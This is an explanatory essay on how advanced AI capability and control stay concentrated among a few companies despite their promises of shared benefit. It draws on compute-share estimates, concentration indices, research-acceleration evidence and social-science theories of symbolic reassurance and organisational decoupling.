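# How AI capability can stay concentrated despite promises of shared benefit, and how to detect it

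## What is promised and what can be shared

Companies that develop advanced AI commonly promise that everyone will benefit from it. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and Google DeepMind says it is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone". Meanwhile, a few organisations keep the specialised chips and data centres (together called compute), research staff and trained models needed to build the strongest systems.

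OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which the company published in April 2026. In the same statement, he defended "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as an expression of the company's belief in universal prosperity. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German news site heise online, noted the apparent contradiction and reported OpenAI's answer that nobody can offer powerful AI on a large scale without such infrastructure. That answer is coherent, since plentiful computing does let more people use AI. But it also leaves OpenAI holding more data centres, and whether that breaks the promise depends on what the company promised to share.

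### Four things a promise can cover

*Use* is the ability to give questions or tasks to an AI system that someone else runs. *Proceeds* are the money made from AI, whether it reaches people as profit, tax, grants or dividends. *Capability* is the ability to build, run and change the most capable AI systems without anyone else's permission. *Control* is the power to decide what a system may do, who may use it and when access ends.

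Electricity shows that people can have use, proceeds, capability or control without having the others. *Built for broad benefit*, the plan for OpenAI by its leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026), also makes the comparison with electricity, opening with power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. If every house in a county has electric lamps, every household has use, even if one company owns all the power stations and keeps all the profit. Residents who receive a yearly cheque from the utility's surplus have proceeds, even if they live beyond the reach of its power lines. A farmer with a generator, fuel and the skill to repair it has capability, at least on the scale of a farm, but no say over what his neighbours pay. The commission that sets tariffs and rules on disconnections has control, and can regulate the utility strictly even if none of its members could build a turbine.

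*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two older inventions that show the same separation in practice. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them under surgical draperies for more than three generations. Their patients had the use of the forceps, but no other surgeon could make them. After the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723, forceps became standard practice within a decade, first in Europe. Volvo took the opposite course with the three-point seat belt in 1959. It gave up royalties by filing an open patent that let any rival manufacture the belt, and other manufacturers gained the ability to make it.

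Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) drew nearly the same distinctions in *Democratising AI*. They found that AI companies used "democratising" to mean widening four things: use, development, profits and governance. Their "development" is broader than capability, since it includes tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that let people without programming experience build their own models. People who build this way still depend on the tool's owner, so they have gained a richer kind of use. The paper still rightly concludes that wider access differs from a wider say in decisions, and that the two can conflict, because a public with a real say might choose to restrict access.

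### The promises, word by word

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 statements from a conference of AI researchers. Principle 14, on shared benefit, reads "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." Giving people the use of AI, or money from it, would satisfy "benefit". "Empower" might extend to capability, but the wording also permits a weaker reading, since an application that helps someone draft a formal complaint empowers that person in the ordinary sense. Principle 15, on shared prosperity, concerns proceeds. Under principle 17, the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should respect and improve civic processes, which takes the holders of control as given and regulates their conduct. Principle 23 reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization", but does not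 specify who should hold it.

The institute's own commentary nearly identified this gap. Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, observed that whoever creates a technology normally takes complete control of its distribution. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, told her that some company or nation would have advanced AI first, and described the principle as advance notice to the holder that "It's not yours." That is a strong claim about ownership, but the one-line principle only requires the holder to share benefits. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, a critique, illustrated this weakness by arguing that principles 14 and 15 could amount to subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs, alongside enormous wealth for others.

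OpenAI's Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, begins with a heading on "broadly distributed benefits". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to using "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoiding enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power". The company thus expected to have control and promised to exercise it well. The second commitment covers uses of AI, so it barely addresses the concentration that arises when one company holds the system, and "unduly" allows some concentration anyway. OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages something for people who do not manage it themselves.

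The Charter's provisions on capability, by contrast, favor concentration. OpenAI held that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" in order to influence how AGI affects society. It was publishing most of its research at the time but warned that safety and security concerns would reduce this. It also pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, to avoid a race without time for safety precautions. If OpenAI had carried out this pledge, it would have pooled capability in one project.

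OpenAI had once promised more. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the mission statements in the company's US tax filings. For 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". That sentence was gone by the filing for 2020. The aim of having AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" remained until the filing for 2023, and the next filing has only the short formula about benefiting all of humanity. Gioino's article is mainly about the removal of the word "safely", but the loss of "evenly" matters more for distribution, because any benefit to everyone, however small or lopsided, fits the short formula.

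In *Our principles* Altman added a clause on control that is more explicit than anything in the Charter. He wrote that OpenAI needs to give everyone access and also ensure that "key decisions about AI" come out of democratic processes and are "not just made by AI labs". "Not just" implies that the labs would still help make them, and Altman named no process and no decision that OpenAI would hand over. The rest is mostly about use, such as people accomplishing more and more valuable tasks "with our services". He suggested that governments may need to consider new economic models for sharing the proceeds. He also reserved the right to trade "some empowerment for more resilience" in future, so OpenAI would still decide how much latitude users have. He did not promise to share capability in the strict sense. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that Altman did not offer competing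 providers as the alternative to concentration, which lets OpenAI remain a central provider and still present itself as a vehicle of decentralisation. That is a fair reading of the access clause, though it gives little weight to the clause on democratic decisions.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the new text omits the pledge to step aside for another project. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts before it proceeds further. The new text also omits the fiduciary duty to humanity. Yet OpenAI did not formally retire the Charter, which contains the pledge and was still on its website in August 2026, alongside the new principles.

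OpenAI's most generous wording came in June, six weeks after *Our principles*, when Altman and Pachocki wrote that many people, companies, communities and countries should be able to "build, benefit, and hold power", which covers all four things. They then listed the company's three main goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. The growth goal would share proceeds and the personal AGI would share use, but the automated researcher would add to OpenAI's own capability. They also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development. That proposal concerns control, and carrying it out depends on states. In a policy agenda from the same month, OpenAI (2026) said it offers ChatGPT free of charge because everyone should be able to participate in AI's new opportunities,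 so participation there means use.

Google DeepMind promises less, which leaves less to interpret. The page for its short film *Finding humour in AI* gives its mission as "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The lab's description of itself mentions its "unparalleled computing infrastructure" in the sentence just before the one about benefiting everyone. The mission includes no promise about who holds that infrastructure, so the two statements are consistent.

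A promise of shared benefit can leave out capability and control in good faith. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they separate from any right to a say in how it is governed. They think people probably have that right too, but their argument does not depend on it. By their standard, cheap services or redistributed profits could satisfy the claim to benefit.

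### What "open" meant in January 2016

OpenAI's founders had settled on a similar distinction within weeks of starting the organisation. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, then one of OpenAI's backers, that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post on the subject. The correspondence, a document in the *Musk v. Altman* case, appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, took up the post's scenario of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to overwhelming ability. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous party with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

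Sutskever therefore thought it would make sense to become less open as AI came nearer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

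After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange to show he had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The exchange is good evidence of that, but it also shows that the founders meant to share AI's benefits while eventually withholding the capability itself, and that they had a safety reason for doing so. The tax filings for 2016 and 2017 are compatible with the email, since "along the way" sets no end date. But a member of the public who read that OpenAI wanted to share its capabilities could not have known that its leaders already expected to stop.

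### Three forms of benefit sharing

The promises include little detail about how benefits would be shared. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the practical options for spreading AI's benefits across borders into three forms: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. The table compares these forms by use, proceeds, capability and control. Access has two rows because a downloadable model gives its recipient much more than an account on someone else's service.

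| Form of sharing | Examples from Dennis and colleagues | What recipients gain | What the provider can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, cloud credits, data, technical training, details of training methods | Capability, if enough of these arrive together and stay | Ownership of the chips, where it grants only cloud credits |
| Access through a service | Applications; programming interfaces (APIs) that connect other software to a model | Use | Capability and control |
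| Access by download | Models with open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download | Use, plus the part of capability that consists in running and changing the model | The means to build the next model |
| Financial proceeds | Cash transfers, company shares, a global fund | Proceeds | Capability, and usually control |

Sharing resources seems to be the direct way to share capability, but Dennis and colleagues add two qualifications. Chips are of limited value to a country without engineers, and training data is of limited value to a country without chips. Cloud computing providers can also grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed, which Dennis and colleagues consider an advantage, but it leaves the recipient computing on the provider's terms. Price can limit even the use of AI. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of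 average income in low-income countries.

Control has no row because Dennis and colleagues followed the stages of production, from inputs through systems to profits, and decision-making is not one of them. They discuss control elsewhere, mostly warning that a leading state could go back on its commitments and leave recipients more dependent than before, or attach conditions such as a ban on developing competing models. Their remedy includes giving low- and middle-income countries seats in the forums where governments and companies set AI rules. Sharing use and proceeds may be enough for a scheme that aims at economic growth, but it is not enough for one that aims at technological self-determination, the capacity of a country to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside influence.

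### Real and nominal distribution

*Real distribution* is a lasting increase in the number of parties that hold capability or control. *Nominal distribution* spreads use or proceeds but leaves capability and control with the same parties. A year of free cloud computing is nominal distribution if, when it ends, the recipients can do no more on their own than they could before.

Nominal distribution can still be very valuable, and it is sometimes the better arrangement. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone malicious could easily use to find toxins. A few vetted researchers might run it while the medicines go to anyone who needs them. Real distribution can reduce the number of users. Giving a public assembly binding authority over a model's release adds a party that holds control, but fewer people have access if the assembly decides to restrict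 the release.

The distinction depends on outcomes, not sincerity. Altman may mean what he says about universal prosperity, but if AI reaches everyone through data centres that OpenAI and a few rivals control, the distribution is nominal. Capability can also spread against a company's wishes. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to researchers and others it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues report that someone leaked them within about a week, which let outsiders run and modify the model. Self-interest can spread capability too. OpenAI published research in its early years partly to attract recruits, and the research was just as useful to other laboratories.

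## Who holds AI capability and how their lead renews itself

A developer needs advanced chips, data centres to run them and people who can use both well to build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies lead in each of these, though not always the same ones. The most detailed public estimates of their shares come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI cautions that chips also differ in memory and software, so the conversion is approximate and works best for model training.

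### Shares at each layer

Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei supply the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Only Huawei is based outside the United States, and Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has also shelved its worldwide chip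 rollout because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make. Buyers outside China therefore still have no large alternative to US suppliers.

Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. The five largest US hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest fleets of data centres, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter gave lower figures from the same data project: about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. Its announcement of the dataset, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is closer to the higher figure, at "over 70%". In both sets of figures, the five companies' share rose by seven or eight percentage points in less than two years.

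Google owned about a quarter of the total, equivalent to some 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks a significant number of chips may have been smuggled, but probably not the millions needed to close the gap.

Companies that build frontier models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five leading developers, covering research, training and running models for customers.

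| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
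| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI itself |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) had already concluded that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The fraction depends on how long new chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five used 51%. Much of the rest goes to recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller AI developers, and models for images, biology and robotics.

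In the strict sense, a company holds AI capability only if it needs nobody else's permission to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't meet that standard because they rent computing power, some of it from direct competitors. Google trains its own frontier models while renting chips to Anthropic, and in 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The contracts may be hard to break, and the suppliers want the income, but they can decline to renew.

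Frontier models come from even fewer places than chips do. Epoch AI, using an index that combines results from many tests, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Among models released up to December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 154, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 150, but the uncertainty intervals of all three overlapped. Models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored about 145. The count by country is slightly imprecise because Epoch's data assigns Google DeepMind to both the United States and the United Kingdom.

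A November 2026 comparison of single sites shows a large hardware gap between the United States and China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, used the heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Meanwhile, the record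 capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### How the verdict changes with the unit

Economists have two common measures of concentration. The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few firms, so the five-firm ratio for ownership of AI compute is 71%. It would also be 71% if one firm owned 67% and four others owned 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index distinguishes these cases by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding them up:

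HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies generally consider a market that scores between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated.

The index for ownership of AI compute is somewhere between 1,150 and 1,550. By the standard of US merger policy, that is only moderately concentrated, even though five companies own 71% of the compute. Google's 25% share contributes 625 points, and Meta's, which Epoch puts at roughly 10%, contributes 100. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own another 36% between them. They contribute 432 points if they have 12% each, and about 690 if Microsoft has as much as Google and the other two split the remainder. The last 29% adds almost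 nothing if thousands of owners share it, and about 140 points if each owner has 5%.

Other ways of counting give very different results. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect data centres in the United States to have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, against over 24 in China and about 31 in the other regions they cover. The table uses these figures for data centres by location, though they include data centres that do no AI work.

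| Unit | Largest shares | Index | Reading by the US thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operating AI compute, by developer using it | OpenAI 11%, Google DeepMind 10% | About 330–560 | Unconcentrated |
| All AI compute, by owner | Google 25%, Meta 10% | About 1,150–1,550 | Moderately concentrated |
| Compute of the five frontier developers only | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% | About 2,200 | Highly concentrated |
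| Data-centre power, by location | United States 50%, China 22% | Above 3,000 | Highly concentrated |
| All AI compute, by owner's country | United States at least 71% | Above 5,000 | Highly concentrated |

The first row assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running and that no other user had more than SpaceXAI. Its score is low because it counts chips that recommend videos in the same market as chips that train frontier models. The third row defines the market too narrowly. Five firms of equal size would score 2,000, so any market limited to five developers will count as highly concentrated. In the country rows, China has just over 5% of AI chips but more than a fifth of data-centre power, so its share depends on the measure used.

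The count by owner is the most useful for judging whether distribution is real, because owners can refuse access. It still misses dependence between the layers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several models can look like competitors while relying on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. The ownership index can also fall without any newcomer gaining capability. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both interested in investing in their own computing capacity, and that Anthropic plans to buy a large number of Google's chips. Such purchases would lower the index and make the two companies somewhat less dependent on the firms they rent from, without adding a frontier developer. A new developer with its own chips and a model near the frontier would be stronger evidence of real distribution.

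### The loop

Shares measured at one point in time cannot show whether a lead will last. The leading developers can renew their lead by spending revenue on compute, which lets them build better models. Those models bring in more revenue and speed up research on the next ones.

The first link is visible in company spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Revenue does not cover all of this spending, but its fast growth persuades investors to fund the rest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding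 Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covered.

Compute then improves models in two ways. A developer can train a larger model for longer, and it can run more experiments to learn which training methods work. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A competitor with the money for one large training run would still lack the findings from those experiments.

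Better models have brought the leading developers customers, especially for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks. Their success also raises costs for everyone else who rents AI chips, including smaller developers. Epoch names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting AI chips in 2026.

The two companies' compute has been growing about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for the world as a whole. If they started with 20% of the total, at those rates they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. The ratio between the two growth rates is still a useful indicator, because as long as it stays above one, the leaders' share is rising, even if many others are also getting more compute.

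### Does AI speed up AI research?

The last link, from better models to faster research, matters most for whether others can catch up, and until recently the evidence for it was thin. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. Surveys and trials disagreed widely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited an internal Anthropic survey in which staff estimated an average coding speedup of about 4-fold, and a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found a 1.04- to 1.2-fold speedup. METR thought its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

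METR staff then spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be a weak guide to messier work.

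Anthropic invited the assessment, and METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A bigger difficulty for outsiders is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This may well be responsible, but it means that Anthropic believes it knows things about AI research that its competitors do not, and intends to keep them secret.

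Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project used METR's findings to make a forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their simpler extrapolations put its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

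METR's report was the largest single influence on this forecast, so the forecast does not independently confirm it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites Anthropic's filing to go public, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is roughly double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already passed that threshold. Together, the evidence makes a real speedup at one company likely, but its size is still very uncertain.

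A research speedup from AI widens a company's lead only if competitors do not get the same help. Anyone can pay for Anthropic's released models, so part of the benefit spreads to other laboratories and universities. The part that stays inside the company comes from unreleased models and secret methods. Measuring research speed at developers that rely on publicly available models could show how large that part is. If they sped up as much as Anthropic did, AI would be accelerating research across the field without changing which companies lead.

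### What would break the loop

The two leading companies can currently increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows, because other users hold most of the chips and the companies can take over some of that compute. If they come to hold most of the chips themselves, they will be able to grow only as fast as the industry builds. Epoch estimates that total spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and that keeping up 4-fold growth after that point would mean more than doubling the spending every year. This slowdown would limit how fast the leaders improve, but it would come when their share was highest.

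Weak revenue would do more to help other developers compete. If customers decide that cheaper models are good enough, or if competition from open models forces prices down, the leaders will have less money for the next round of data centres. Developers with small budgets would then be less far behind in compute.

Governments or the companies could also interrupt the loop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September 2026 to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A universal pause would suspend the research link but leave chip ownership roughly as it is. Export policy could shift the balance between countries much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The council opposes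 such sales because it expects them to help Chinese laboratories close the gap. Theft can also end a lead that rests on secrets. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that automates research, and perhaps the model itself.

### Do small budgets catch up?

The loop might also weaken without any of these events, if extra compute simply stops making much difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will. They call a model "meek" if its developer never increases the budget for training. Their starting point is a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

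L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is the effective compute used in training, and L₀ is a floor that no model can get below. In this version, A is 1070, α is 0.155 and L₀ is 1.7. Because α is small, each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute.

Better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, so the effective compute of a meek developer grows 3.92-fold a year without any extra spending. A frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, the difference in loss between their models after t years is

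A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start. With these numbers, the gap grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks, to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the frontier developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much. Both models are approaching the same floor, and the meek one gets there later.

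The data that Gundlach and colleagues collected partly supports this. Among commercial models, those priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) moved close to the best models on a test of general knowledge. But people who pay for a cheap model gain only the use of it, and someone else may have spent a fortune training it. The researchers found the data inconclusive on whether developers with small training budgets are catching up, which is the question that concerns capability, and the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubted whether their model holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since such systems are no longer approaching the fixed limit of predicting human text.

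Two of the three also had second thoughts about the measure itself, as did Thompson, the third. With two further colleagues at MIT they published a reply in July 2026, and Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the same models can converge on one measure of performance and drift apart on another. A measure is meek, in their terms, if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero even when one developer's compute keeps growing exponentially faster. They call it "mighty" if the gap persists. They prove two conditions:

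- If performance has an upper limit, the gap closes. A test with a maximum score of 100% is an example.
- If performance has no upper limit and grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The second condition is very demanding, because few measures of practical interest grow slowly enough for the gap to disappear. When compute grows exponentially at two different rates, its logarithms follow straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between them keeps widening. Taking the logarithm again makes the gap constant. The gap disappears only for measures that grow even more slowly than this double logarithm of compute.

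Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between. Her success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve her almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task an agent can finish with reasonable reliability. Task length has no obvious limit, so he will keep gaining from larger models. The success rate and the task length can both come from the same underlying error rate. In chess, a cheap phone now beats the world champion, so the gap between cheap and expensive systems has closed for anyone who only needs to beat humans, even though the best programs can still improve against one another.

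In a winner-take-all competition, such as a contract awarded to the best-performing model, the frontier developer can keep winning with a lead too small to matter for anything else. Such competitions are common in business and war, although the July paper's theorems don't cover them. They give leading developers a reason to keep spending after most users have stopped noticing their lead.

Both papers also assume that progress in chips and algorithms reaches everyone, but the redactions in METR's report suggest that some of it does not. If the frontier developer in the original model keeps secret a factor of 2 of the yearly 2.8-fold gain from algorithms, it still improves 14-fold a year, but the meek developer's effective compute grows less than 2-fold. The largest gap doubles to about 0.40, and the gap after ten years is 0.29 instead of 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap on a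 bounded measure still closes eventually as long as some progress is shared. But if AI has begun to automate research inside the leading companies, much could change during the extra years before the gap closes.

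## Why promises and practice can diverge without bad faith

Companies that promise to spread AI's benefits have also been extending their own lead. This gap between promise and practice does not by itself prove that the promises were insincere. Social scientists have studied similar gaps in utility regulation, schools and governments, and four of their best-known explanations apply even when everyone involved is sincere.

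### Reassurance for the public, resources for the organised

Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, asked why people often stop pressing for something once the government has promised it, whether or not they receive it. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (Edelman, 1960) distinguishes an interest in resources, which include goods and freedom to act, from an interest in symbols suggesting that a threat is under control. In his explanation, many people share a worry they cannot easily check, such as whether the electricity company overcharges them. They are unorganised and poorly informed, but the company knows exactly which rules affect its profits. When the government creates a commission to supervise prices, the public feels protected and turns to other matters, while the company keeps negotiating over how the commission applies the rules.

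Edelman (1973) argued in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that utilities would face massive protests if they raised prices substantially every year or two on their own authority, but that few people object when a state commission approves the same increases. He did not think this required lying. Officials want reassurance too, and he thought the most powerful political symbols came from people who believed in them.

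Edelman's theory predicts that the parts of a law that least affect who gets what will receive the most publicity. In a 2010 post for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling quotes an example from Edelman's 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*. The US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, was most emphatic about public service in decisions that allowed more concentrated control. Kling applied the theory to Elizabeth Warren, who was then helping to set up a consumer finance agency, and expected her to reassure the public while banks kept the resources. A reader objected that banks would have little reason to fight her, as they were doing, if she was only a symbol. Another replied that the banks might be pretending. Still, when organised interests put substantial money or effort into resisting a measure, that is some evidence that it is more than symbolic.

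Edelman also noted that symbols fail when people can see the result for themselves. Residents who ask for a traffic light know whether they got one. In AI, anyone can check whether a chatbot answers, but few people can check who could switch it off or which models a company has kept back. Companies have more reason to keep promises about use than promises about control, because the public would notice a broken promise about use sooner.

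### Declarations that float free of daily work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains *decoupling*, a lasting gap between what an organisation formally declares and what it does. Society has settled ideas about what a responsible organisation should have, such as a safety department or an economist's forecast. An organisation that adopts these things gains legitimacy. Investors, employees and governments accept it as proper, so it can raise money and recruit more easily. But general rules often suit particular work badly, and different supporters want incompatible things. Enforcing every declaration would disrupt the work, and abandoning the declarations would lose support, so the organisation keeps its declarations but ties its work to them only loosely.

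Managers keep inspection light because it would expose the gap between what the organization declares and what it does, and outsiders such as accreditors and trustees often prefer not to look closely either. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan considered the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", since people who commit themselves to the declarations also work informally to make things turn out well.

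If this theory is right, organisations in the same industry will make similar declarations but behave differently. Their goals will be vague and data on their results scarce, as when hospitals count the patients they treat instead of those they cure. Decoupling will also be worst where outsiders cannot judge the product. A buyer can judge a car much more easily than a high school education, and "benefit to humanity" is harder to judge than either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their missions in almost the same words, but this is weak evidence for the theory because sincere organisations with the same aim would do so too. Meyer and Rowan proposed hypotheses but offered no data of their own to test them.

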